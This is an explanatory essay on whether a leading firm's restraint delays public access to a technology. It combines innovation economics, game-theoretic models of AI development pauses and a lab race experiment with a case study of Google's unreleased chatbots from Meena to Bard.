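# Can one cautious leader delay a technology? Incumbents that held back and entrants that released

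## What restraint is and how to measure the delay it causes

Companies sometimes get a technology working and then decline to release it. Google engineers had built a conversational program by 2020 and wanted to let outsiders use it, but the company's leadership refused, citing safety and fairness, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. In November 2022 OpenAI, a far smaller company, launched ChatGPT, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February. It is unclear whether Google's caution made the public wait longer for a chatbot, and if so, how much longer.

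The same question now applies to much more powerful systems. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that one laboratory could pause alone and immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause and "would change who the front-runner is". Whether one firm's restraint achieves more than that depends on the timing of a few events.

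### Leaders, entrants and restraint

The leader, or incumbent, is the firm that has a working version of a technology first or in its strongest form. It usually has an established business to protect. An entrant is a firm or group with less to lose that can build a comparable product and may release it first. Release means making the technology available to the general public or to any paying customer. Research papers, use inside the firm and demonstrations do not count. For example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented recorded conversations with the company's chatbot at its 2021 conference, but the audience could not try the chatbot themselves.

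Restraint is a firm's decision not to release something it could release. Holding time is the time between the date a leader could have released a technology and the date it did. Delay is how much later the public gets the technology, from anyone, than it would have without the leader's restraint. How much delay a given holding time causes depends largely on the replication lag, which is the time a rival needs to match a capability the leader already has.

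Restraint can be hard to tell from unreadiness. Suppose a prototype performs well in a demonstration but gives a false or offensive answer one time in ten. Its engineers may sincerely consider it finished while their managers sincerely consider it a research project. The failure rate alone doesn't show who is right, because people will tolerate one bad answer in ten from a program that suggests films but not from one that steers a car. A more useful test is whether a competent firm with less to lose would release the same prototype. If it would, the leader is exercising restraint by holding it back, and if no competent firm would, the product is not ready. The test is rough, because entrants can be reckless and because customers forgive a start-up for mistakes that they would hold against a famous company.

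Google's own explanations mix unreadiness with restraint. A spokesman quoted by Fox Business claimed unreadiness, saying that a research prototype falls far short of something dependable and safe enough for everyday use. At the Dreamforce conference in October 2025, Pichai said that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" and that the program still had many issues, NDTV reported. But he also said that it had not reached a level where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product". That standard was specific to Google. An entrant with the same program might have applied a lower one, and to that extent Google's waiting was restraint.

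### The measure

Let L be the date on which the leader would have released, L′ the date on which it releases under restraint, and E the earliest date on which any rival releases. If the leader's choice has no effect on rivals, then

delay = min(L′, E) − min(L, E)

where "min" means the earlier of the two dates. The first term is the date on which the public gets the technology when the leader holds back, and the second is the date on which it would have had it otherwise.

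If a leader could release at month 0 but waits until month 30, the holding time is 30 months. If an entrant releases at month 18, the delay is min(30, 18) − min(0, 18), or 18 months. During the last 12 months of holding, the leader loses customers to the entrant, but the technology is already available. If the entrant instead released at month 40, the delay would be the full 30 months. If it released before month 0, there would be no delay. As long as rivals do not react, the delay cannot exceed the holding time or the rival's distance behind the leader.

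The prototype that fails one time in ten shows how much the measured delay can depend on L. Suppose it first works at month 0, its makers reduce the failure rate to one in a hundred by month 12, and the delay ends at month 18. Someone who thinks the prototype was ready at the start will put the delay at 18 months, while someone who thinks it became ready only at month 12 will put it at 6. Their estimates differ by a factor of three even though they agree about every event.

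L′ does not affect the delay once a rival has released. Leaders often give up their restraint at that point. Google, for example, said it wanted to get Bard to testers, even if imperfect, because there was so much excitement. Such a change of mind shortens the holding time but not the delay, because the public already has the rival's product. However, comparing dates this way requires products of roughly equal capability. If the entrant's product is much weaker, the public is still waiting for the stronger one.

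Economists who study patent races make a similar subtraction. *Distributional Competition* (2026) models firms racing to a breakthrough. Each firm cares about winning the whole prize, while a social planner counts only how much sooner the breakthrough comes than it would have from the firm's rivals. The delay caused by a firm's restraint is the speed-up it would have contributed.

### The number of rivals

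A leader usually faces more than one entrant, and the public's wait ends when the first of them releases. Suppose that each rival's time to release is random, independent of the others, and exponentially distributed with an average of 24 months. This means that a rival that has not yet released has the same chance of doing so each month, however long it has already taken. The assumption is common in this field. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024), for example, describes a patent race in which each firm's success arrives in this way, sooner on average if the firm invests more, and connects it to a 1979 paper by Loury.

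The chance that one rival has still not released by month t is e^(−t/24). The chance that none of n rivals has released is that number to the nth power, or e^(−nt/24), so the time to the first release is also exponentially distributed, with an average of 24/n months. Each rival still takes 24 months on average, but the expected first release comes after 8 months with three rivals and after 2.4 months with ten.

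| Number of rivals | Average date of first rival release | Average delay if the leader holds for 30 months | Average date of first rival release if all must first wait 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 17.1 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 7.8 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 2.4 months | 13.2 months |

When rivals differ in speed, each counts in proportion to its release rate. A rival that takes 12 months on average to release adds as much to the combined rate as two that average 24 months each, and it has an even chance of releasing before both of them.

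These figures depend heavily on the assumptions that each rival has a constant monthly chance of releasing and that the rivals' chances are independent. A constant chance implies that a rival two years into its work is no closer to release than one that has just started, and with ten rivals it gives a 34% chance that somebody releases within the first month. Few technologies that need long development behave like that. Independence is also doubtful, because rivals may all be waiting for the same chip, regulator or missing idea. The last column of the table keeps each rival's average wait at 24 months but splits it into a 12-month obstacle that all rivals share and a separate wait for each firm that averages 12 months. Extra rivals then bring the first release closer to month 12, but never earlier. If the shared obstacle accounts for the entire wait, ten rivals release no sooner than one.

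E is a release date, so a rival that can build the product but holds it back does not shorten the public's wait. Anthropic also had an unreleased chatbot in 2022 and could have ended the wait by releasing it, but did not.

### When rivals react

A leader's release can bring forward the entrant's date, which we have treated as fixed so far. It shows that the technology works and that people want it, and it gives competitors a product to take apart. In AI, competitors can also train their own models on the released model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Holding back denies rivals this help, but it also leaves a market unserved and can drive away the people who built the product. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had worked on Google's chatbot, left in 2021 to found a company, and Shazeer later explained that they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

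The formula then needs two dates for the rival, one for each choice the leader might make:

delay = min(L′, E_hold) − min(L, E_release)

Suppose again that the leader could release at month 0 but holds until month 30, and that a rival would have copied a released product by month 10. If the rival has nothing to copy and so takes until month 24, the delay is 24 months. If the empty market attracts money and staff and the rival releases at month 8, the delay is 8 months. Neither delay equals the 10 months a rival takes to follow a release, which is the figure outsiders most often get to observe. E_release matters only when a rival releases before L, which may happen through preemption, where the rival expects the leader to launch and hurries to be first.

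Firms can also withhold a product while publishing the research behind it. OpenAI built ChatGPT partly on advances by Google researchers, so Google did not keep its ideas from rivals by holding back its product.

How quickly rivals catch up is disputed. RAND, the American research institute, describes two views of advanced AI. In one, rivals invest and imitate until early leads erode, and the main uncertainty is how fast the technology spreads. In the other, AI could break this pattern. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), distinguishes calendar lag from catch-up time. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the leader could halt and still remain ahead. Gan models two countries, but the distinction applies equally to firms.

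Calendar lag and catch-up time differ because a follower advances in two ways. Each month, its own research closes a fixed amount, a, of the gap, and diffusion of the leader's knowledge closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap G remains. A follower that keeps pace with a moving leader therefore has a calendar lag of G/(a + δG). Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks and diffusion contributes less and less, until the follower is advancing almost entirely through its own research. The catch-up time is (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a), which is longer than the calendar lag whenever there is any diffusion.

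Gan takes his inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. The group judged that the United States led China by about four to eight months, but that China would need approximately a year to catch up if American development stopped, since much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, which owes 81% of its initial progress to diffusion, would take 12.0 months to catch up. A follower that keeps the same lag purely through its own research would take 6.0 months. One with no diffusion but as much computing power as the leader would take only 4.4 months, because it has more computing power than the leader had at the same stage. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and nobody has measured the diffusion share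 directly, but they are enough to show that the lag alone is not an estimate of the delay.

In Gan's model, the leader stops its research, but a firm that only withholds a product usually keeps working. The model's equations also cover that case if speeds are constant, and the delay then depends on how much else the leader lets out. If its ideas keep leaking, the follower reaches the level of the withheld product after six months, which is the calendar lag. If the leader works in perfect secrecy, so that no ideas diffuse, a follower that had got about 80% of its progress by diffusion needs roughly 29 months.

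### What a rival to a chatbot has to build

Every modern chatbot is built on a language model, a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. It writes by making one prediction after another. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its predictions improve. This first stage of training takes a great deal of computing power and produces a program that continues text well but is unreliable at answering questions.

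Developers commonly close that gap with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare several answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the second model. A rival with a capable language model still needs to do more work to turn it into a pleasant chatbot, but much less than it would take to train the model from scratch.

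Most companies offer their chatbots over the internet and keep the weights on their own machines, so they can still restrict or withdraw the product. A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall these open weights, and firms that could not have afforded the first stage of training can build products on them. Once an entrant has published open weights at a given level of capability, a leader that keeps holding back a product of that level increases its own holding time but does not add to the delay.

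## Why a leader waits when a smaller rival does not

People who favour releasing a doubtful technology often argue that if one firm does not release it, someone else will. They claim that rivals have the capability, or soon will, and that at least one of them will release the technology whatever the leader does. Holding back would therefore barely change when the public gets it, and the leader would give up a market without protecting anyone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe similar reasoning about slowing AI development, in which each firm expects a rival to press ahead if it slows down. They cite versions of it by the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen.

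The claim about the date does not follow from the other two, because a rival that is certain to release may not do so for a long time. Anyone who uses the argument needs to say when the rival will release, not only that it will.

The claim that rivals will release "whatever the leader does" also holds only if they decide independently of the leader. Imagine five firms that could each release a product, but would hold it back if they trusted the other four to do the same. If each believes that someone else will release, all five release, and each can point to the others as proof that it was right. Whether rivals decide independently of the leader depends on what they stand to gain and on what they can see and expect of each other.

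### The replacement effect

An incumbent's existing profit reduces what it gains from an innovation. Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, showed this for an invention that makes a product cheaper to produce. If a monopolist earns P before the invention and P′ after it, its gain is P′ − P. An inventor with no earlier profit can gain as much as P′.

Suppose an incumbent earns $100 million a year and would earn $120 million after releasing a new product, because most of the new product's customers would come from the old one. It gains $20 million. An entrant with a weaker brand would earn only $60 million from the same product, but all of that is gain. The entrant therefore gains three times as much from releasing, even though it would earn half as much as the incumbent. The incumbent's weaker incentive is known as the "replacement effect", a name that Gilbert (2006) credits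 to the economist Jean Tirole in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation.

Arrow's monopolist was unusually safe because Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent. He wrote that a temporary monopoly, which new firms can enter with their own innovations, is closer to competition for the purposes of his analysis. The replacement effect alone therefore explains why a leader is slow when it faces no threat of entry, but not what it will do once it expects an entrant.

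Arrow's ranking is also less reliable for new products than for cheaper production. Gilbert describes a model by Greenstein and Ramey in which a monopolist gains more from a new product than an entrant would, because it can charge more to the customers who most want the improvement and keep selling the old version to the rest. *Product Innovation Incentives* also finds that the ranking can reverse. In the example above, an incumbent that could earn 170 from the two products together would gain 70, more than the entrant's 60. The replacement effect is most reliable when the new product makes the old one obsolete.

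### Releasing first to keep a rival out

An incumbent that expects a rival to enter should compare its profit after release with what it would earn once the rival arrived, not with its profit today. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982. If entry would cut the incumbent's profit from 100 to 50, and releasing first would raise it to 120, then releasing first is worth 120 − 50 = 70 to the incumbent, which is more than the 60 the entrant would gain. In their model, two firms compete for a patent and the higher spender wins it, so the incumbent outspends the entrant and keeps its monopoly.

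The incumbent wins because a monopolist usually earns more than two competing firms earn together. Here it would earn 120 alone, while the two firms would earn 110 together (50 for the incumbent and 60 for the entrant). Because of this difference of 10, winning is worth 70 to the incumbent (120 minus 50) and 60 to the entrant.

Suppose that release would also cost the leader an average of 40 a year in lawsuits and lost trust. If it faces no rival, releasing gains it 20 and costs it 40, so it holds back. If a rival is certain to come and an early release would keep that rival out, releasing gains it 70, which is worth the cost. If the leader puts the chance of a rival at p, the expected gain from releasing is 20 + 50p, which exceeds the cost of 40 only when p is above 40%. The leader therefore benefits from waiting only while it thinks a rival probably won't come. News about a competitor can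 end its restraint within days, even if nothing about the product has changed. A leader that underestimates its rivals will keep holding back until one unexpectedly arrives.

This reasoning depends on the early release keeping the rival out, which Gilbert says requires four conditions. The firm that spends most must be nearly certain to win the patent. The patent must block every other way into the market. The incumbent must face no competition in its existing business, and an entrant that wins the patent must be unable to bargain with the incumbent over exclusive rights. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that without the last condition, when firms can sell patents to each other, the entrant wins the race whenever it is better at research, and preemptive patenting never happens.

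Many leaders have no patent that would stop a rival. Suppose the entrant releases whatever the leader does, and the leader earns 65 if it has its own version on sale and 50 if it does not. Releasing then adds only 15, which is less than the 40 it costs. The leader may therefore hold back even when it is certain that someone else will release. The threat of entry speeds up a release most when releasing first would keep the rival out.

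An incumbent might instead buy the entrant's invention and leave it unused. Persson, Norbäck and Olofsson, in *Acquisition for Sleep*, found that this can happen only when the invention is a small improvement. In the example, keeping the entrant out without using its product preserves a profit of 100 instead of 50, so the incumbent would pay up to 50, but the entrant can earn 60 by refusing. If a minor invention would earn the entrant 15 and cost the incumbent 25, both would gain from a sale at any price between 15 and 25. Important technologies are therefore the hardest to suppress by buying them, and a leader with ten potential rivals would have to buy out all of them.

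In the model in *Disruptive Timing*, an entrant can also delay or prevent the incumbent's response by timing its entry well.

### When success is uncertain

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, an incumbent that spends enough is certain to win. Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (working paper 1982, journal article 1983) assumes instead that spending raises a firm's chance of success at each moment but does not guarantee it. According to Gilbert, Reinganum showed that the incumbent then invests less than the entrant if the innovation is "drastic", meaning that the old product no longer limits what the winner can charge.

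The incumbent holds back because the new product would end the profit it still earns from its existing business. Suppose that the existing business earns 100 a year, the new product would earn its owner 120 a year, the firm that loses the race would earn nothing, and firms discount future profits at 10% a year. Owning the new product is then worth 1,200 in today's money. With no rival in sight, the existing business is worth 1,000, so succeeding today gains the incumbent 200. If a rival would take ten years on average to succeed, the existing business is worth only 500 and the gain rises to 700. If the rival would take one year on average, the gain is about 1,109. An entrant with no existing business gains the full 1,200 in every case. A closer rival therefore gives the incumbent more reason to hurry, but never as much as the entrant has.

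The result can fail when the old product remains a good substitute for the new one. Gilbert reports that it is easy to construct plausible examples of this in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate.

Reinganum's firms also learn nothing from their past research, so none of them can pull ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues, 1983) studies races in which past research counts. If a firm is sure to succeed once it has done enough research, a follower that is far enough behind cannot win and has no reason to continue. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailing boat that only needs to stay between its competitors and the wind. This is a reason to doubt that rivals will always be able to release the technology, since they may have dropped out of the race. But when discovery involves luck, followers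 can catch up or overtake. In simulations by Doraszelski (2003), which Gilbert also describes, the follower often spends more than the leader, which can rely on the knowledge it has accumulated.

### Evidence from hard disk drives

These theories make opposite predictions, and only data can show which effect is larger in a given industry. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured these effects among makers of hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998, when the industry moved to a smaller generation of drives. New firms adopted the new generation sooner than established ones. Igami considered three influences on the incumbents. Cannibalisation, another name for the replacement effect, would delay their adoption, preemption would speed it up, and their costs of innovating could do either, depending on whether they were higher or lower than those of entrants.

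According to a 2011 draft of the paper, he compiled a record of the firms over time from industry publications. He used it to estimate a model in which each firm considers its rivals' future moves when deciding whether to innovate. With such a model, an economist can remove one motive and calculate what the firms would have done without it.

Igami found that incumbents were reluctant to innovate even though they had strong preemptive motives and a substantial cost advantage over entrants. Cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. A 2013 draft put the figure at 51%, so the exact number depends somewhat on how he built the model, but both estimates are more than half.

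This is good evidence that an existing business can keep a capable firm waiting even when it knows that rivals are coming. The gap measures how much less readily incumbents moved than entrants, not how long the technology was delayed, since customers could already buy the new drives from the entrants. The incumbents also had little reason to worry that a smaller disk drive would embarrass them or harm the public, and that worry is a large part of why a leader waits to release an AI system.

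### Why a mistake costs the leader more

A faulty product harms a firm with billions of users more than it harms a start-up because, even if both products fail equally often, more people see the larger firm's failures. Those failures can also reduce trust in the firm's other products. Someone who sees a search company's chatbot invent facts may start to distrust its search results, whereas a start-up with a single product has no other product to discredit. Pichai was describing this kind of harm when he said that people would not have been "okay" with Google putting out its chatbot.

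Liability widens the difference, because a court cannot take more from a firm than the firm owns. Suppose a product has a one in ten chance each year of an error that causes 400 in damage. A large firm that would have to pay in full expects to lose 40, the figure used above. A start-up worth 60 can lose no more than that, so it expects to lose 6. Such a firm, which legal economists call judgment-proof, gains from the risk while its victims bear most of the loss.

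| Situation | Profit if it holds back | Profit if it releases | Value of releasing | Value after the expected cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, no rival coming | 100 | 120 | 20 | −20 |
| Leader, early release keeps a rival out | 50 | 120 | 70 | 30 |
| Leader, rival enters anyway | 50 | 65 | 15 | −25 |
| Entrant | 0 | 60 | 60 | 54 |

The entrant releases, while the leader releases only if it can keep the entrant out. The entrant may be reckless, because it ignores most of the harm its product might do to others. The leader may also be overcautious if it counts losses that are not losses to society, such as customers who move to an equally good competitor.

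A leader does not always have more to lose than a smaller rival. A large firm can afford more testing and better lawyers, and it could survive a scandal that would finish a company with one product. Its expected cost can also fall over time, because its mistakes attract less attention once the public has grown used to the same flaws in a rival's product. In the example, a leader gains 15 by following an entrant, so it will follow as soon as its expected cost falls below 15, which the entrant's release may cause.

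### The unilateralist's curse

Firms with the same motives can still disagree about whether a release would do more good than harm. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed such disagreements in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of well-meaning scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, and any one of them can publish the work alone. Whoever takes the most favourable view of publishing therefore decides in practice, and that person is likely to have overestimated the benefits.

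Suppose that release would be harmful, and that each of five actors has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is 41%. That chance rises to 65% with ten actors and 88% with twenty, even though each actor is as careful as before. This supports the claim that someone will release, even if no rival is greedy or reckless.

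Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose several remedies. The actors can share their evidence and decide together. If five independent actors decide by majority vote, the chance of a mistaken release drops from 41% to 0.9%. If they cannot talk, each can take into account that its own decision matters only if the others have held back, which suggests they see something wrong. To bring the group's risk down to a single actor's original 10%, each of the five would have to be strict enough to have only a 2.1% chance of approving a mistaken release. The actors can also defer to an authority, or to whatever the group as a whole would choose, even when they privately disagree.

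Deference helps when actors err independently, but it can block good releases when most of them err in the same direction. If the release in the example were beneficial, but each of the five actors, out of habit or shared prejudice, still had only a 10% chance of seeing this, at least one would release it 41% of the time when acting alone. A majority vote would release it less than 1% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. A rule that lets any actor veto a release creates the opposite curse. Even if each of the five actors has a 90% chance of correctly approving a good release, at least one will block it 41% of the time.

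Firms that have read the same research and hired from the same laboratories probably make many of the same errors. If they always reached the same judgement, five firms would be no more likely than one to release the technology.

### Whether a rival would stop if the leader did

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If both were sincere, each firm would pause provided it knew the other would too. *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, opens with this exchange and works out when two such firms would stop.

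In the model, each firm's technology advances at a steady speed until the firm stops for good. Advancing raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's, but while either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm continues as long as its profit would grow faster than the risk of disaster accumulates. In one example, profit grows at a rate of 0.8 when the firms are level, with 0.3 coming from a larger prize and 0.5 from a larger share of it. The rate of disaster starts at 0.2 and climbs to 0.8 after about 3.5 units of time. Neither firm goes beyond that point if each can see at once when the other stops. A firm whose rival never advanced would stop after about 1.9 units, because it would already hold most of the market and have little share left to take. Competition can carry the technology much further than a single firm would, but a rival that sees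 the leader stop at about 3.5 units will stop too.

The outcome depends heavily on how quickly firms learn of each other's decisions. If they learn too slowly, another equilibrium appears, in which both race until disaster is certain. But if firms also suspect that their rival might never stop, learning faster can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of that research. Firms can race, or they can pace themselves so that the technology stays level with safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk from racing is low, firms that start level with safety will not pace themselves forever. When the risk is high, pacing is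 an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The middle case applies when the rate of disaster is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The risk rises during an actual race, so the rate used here is the constant one that would be equally damaging. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the middle case runs from 0.5 to 1.

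At a disaster rate of 0.9, two firms that start level with safety each earn a discounted total of 0.400 if they pace together and 0.345 if they race, so both prefer pacing. But if a leader with a small head start slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.340, slightly less than it would by racing. The leader therefore benefits from slowing down only if the rival will do the same after catching up. Within this range, whether "someone else will" is true depends on whether firms believe it.

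Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag between when a firm gains a capability internally and when it deploys it. A rival sees only what the firm has deployed, so a firm that secretly breaks an understanding can race for the whole lag before anyone notices. With g = 0.5, a lag of 12 months lets it build a lead equal to six months of full-speed work. If the risk is in the middle range and never rises above it, pacing survives only when the lag is shorter than some limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models, such as the research group METR, could shorten the lag.

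A leader that withholds a product and says nothing about it lengthens the lag, which makes it harder for rivals to trust that it is going slowly. It can avoid this problem by telling rivals or evaluators what it has. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing the technology, not selling it, so a leader that keeps developing it privately has not stopped the dangerous activity. Both models also include only two firms, while a real leader may face several entrants, including some it has never heard of.

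### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave under this kind of pressure by pairing online participants as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units. But every Unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices from the second round onwards.

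The results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60% (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), and a player's general appetite for risk did not predict the choice. This mildly suggests that heavier penalties alone will not make competitors careful, although both risks were already high.

When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was imitation. After a player chose Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002).

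The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker, and the experiment does not establish that falling behind makes people reckless. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Leaving the player's first-round choice out of the calculation shrank the effect to 27% and raised the p-value to 0.113. In a simpler analysis that averaged over what both players had just done, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant.

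Imitation bears more directly on the claim that someone else will release the technology regardless of what the leader does. These players tended to be more cautious when their opponent was cautious. But each had only one opponent, could see every move that opponent made, and had no investors waiting for a return. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these associations do not prove cause, since each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

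## Google's unreleased chatbots, 2020 to 2022

Google had a very profitable business and a famous name to protect, and for most of this period nobody else offered the public a better chatbot. Its researchers published papers about what they had built, and its executives have since explained the company's caution several times, not always consistently.

### From Meena to Bard

Daniel De Freitas was working on YouTube at Google when he began building a chatbot as a side project in about 2018, according to Fox Business. The chatbot was originally called Meena, and Google revealed it on 28 January 2020. It was a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) compared it with other chatbots and with people in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. Participants chatted about whatever they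 liked, and raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Averaged over the two questions, Meena scored 79%, people scored 86%, and the other chatbots scored at least 23 points lower than Meena. The score did not cover safety or bias.

Google gave those two problems as its reason for not releasing Meena. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, wrote that Google was not offering outsiders even a research demonstration, though it might release the model in the coming months to help other researchers. Google never released it. The team had wanted at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI gave its text generator GPT-2, but Google's leadership refused.

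Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the design behind nearly all modern language models, then joined the project. The team gave the program more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access to it and to add it to Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users. They later asked for a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not let outsiders use it.

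In May 2021 Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual conference, using recorded conversations in which it played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Researchers had prepared the examples only days before, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. A year later Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at the same conference, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had concluded that the program was sentient. Lemoine said Google dropped the idea when his claim caused internal controversy. Google later fired him, and he is the only named source for the plan, so it is less certain than the other events described here.

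Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out LaMDA, at the May 2022 conference. On 25 August it began admitting small groups of Americans who had requested access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). The app limited users to three guided activities, which Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* described. They could name a place and explore it in imagination, have LaMDA break a goal into smaller tasks, or talk with it about dogs. When the app reached New Zealand in October, Google (2022) told users there that the activities were not finished products. The app was closer to a demonstration than a release, because Google admitted so few people and let them do so little.

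OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google declared a "code red", according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, and told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response, as Fortune (2023) reported. On 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft was due to present a version of its search engine Bing that used OpenAI's technology, Google announced Bard, which drew on LaMDA's technology. At a staff meeting in early March, Bard's product lead insisted that it had not launched. Google opened Bard to the public, through a waiting list, on 21 March.

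### Why Google waited

Google's best documented reasons for holding back its chatbots are safety and fairness, which it cited in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT's release made its caution embarrassing. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until that year, also said that Google's leaders had refused a limited release for these reasons. Some employees were thinking of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into expressing support for Hitler.

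But danger to the public does not explain why Google also turned away outside researchers, who could have tested the chatbot without releasing it to millions of people. Google then announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, without having solved the problems. In April 2023, when Bard was already open to the public, Pichai said in an interview excerpted by Murray (2023) that nobody in the field had yet stopped language models from making things up. Google seems to have relaxed its standard, at least on accuracy, once a rival's chatbot with the same fault had become popular.

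Google applied its standards through internal reviews. In 2018 Pichai announced seven AI principles. Search Engine Land's list of them includes avoiding unfair bias and building and testing for safety. Neither sets a pass mark, which leaves much to the reviewers' judgement. A Google spokesman said the chatbot had gone through many reviews over the years and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons.

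In December 2022, employees asked Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI division, whether the company was falling behind. The two executives put more weight on reputation in their answers, saying that Google had similar capabilities but that mistakes would harm it more, according to BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival*. 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) reports that Dean said such programs "can make stuff up" and joked that one might tell you elephants lay the largest eggs. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* adds that both men feared for the company's more trusted products. All three articles rely on the same CNBC report, so they count as one source.

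This fear gained some support in February 2023, when Google's own promotional video showed Bard making an error about the James Webb Space Telescope and the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell sharply (Mollman, 2023, *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). Investors may also have worried that Microsoft would take Google's customers, so the fall can't be attributed to the error alone. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin later said the company had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Brin, 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*).

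The evidence that Google held back to protect search advertising is weaker. Alphabet took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from advertising on searches. Current and former employees said that executives worried a bad public demonstration would hurt that business, which is a fear about reputation. A separate worry would be the replacement effect, in which people who get an answer from a chatbot make fewer searches and see fewer advertisements. People inside the company knew of this possibility, because De Freitas and Shazeer had told colleagues that chatbots would transform search. However, Pichai, Dean and Brin did not mention the replacement effect in their explanations.

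Protecting its search business may well have been one reason Google held back its chatbots, but nobody has shown that it determined any of the company's decisions. By early 2022 Google had internal demonstrations of search products that included answers from programs like LaMDA, so it was not trying to keep the technology out of search entirely. But these demonstrations don't show that Google was unconcerned about advertising revenue, because testing a product internally put none at risk. Executives also worried about website owners, who would lose visitors if a chatbot summarized their pages, and with whom Google already had long-running disputes.

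The best evidence on product quality is in *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022). The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and 92.3% of its replies made sense. When a reply made a claim about the outside world, raters could trace the claim to a known source 73.2% of the time. Some of the other claims were true, but a user would have had trouble checking them. In one test, LaMDA played the role of Mount Everest to teach facts about the mountain, and about 30% of its replies contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source.

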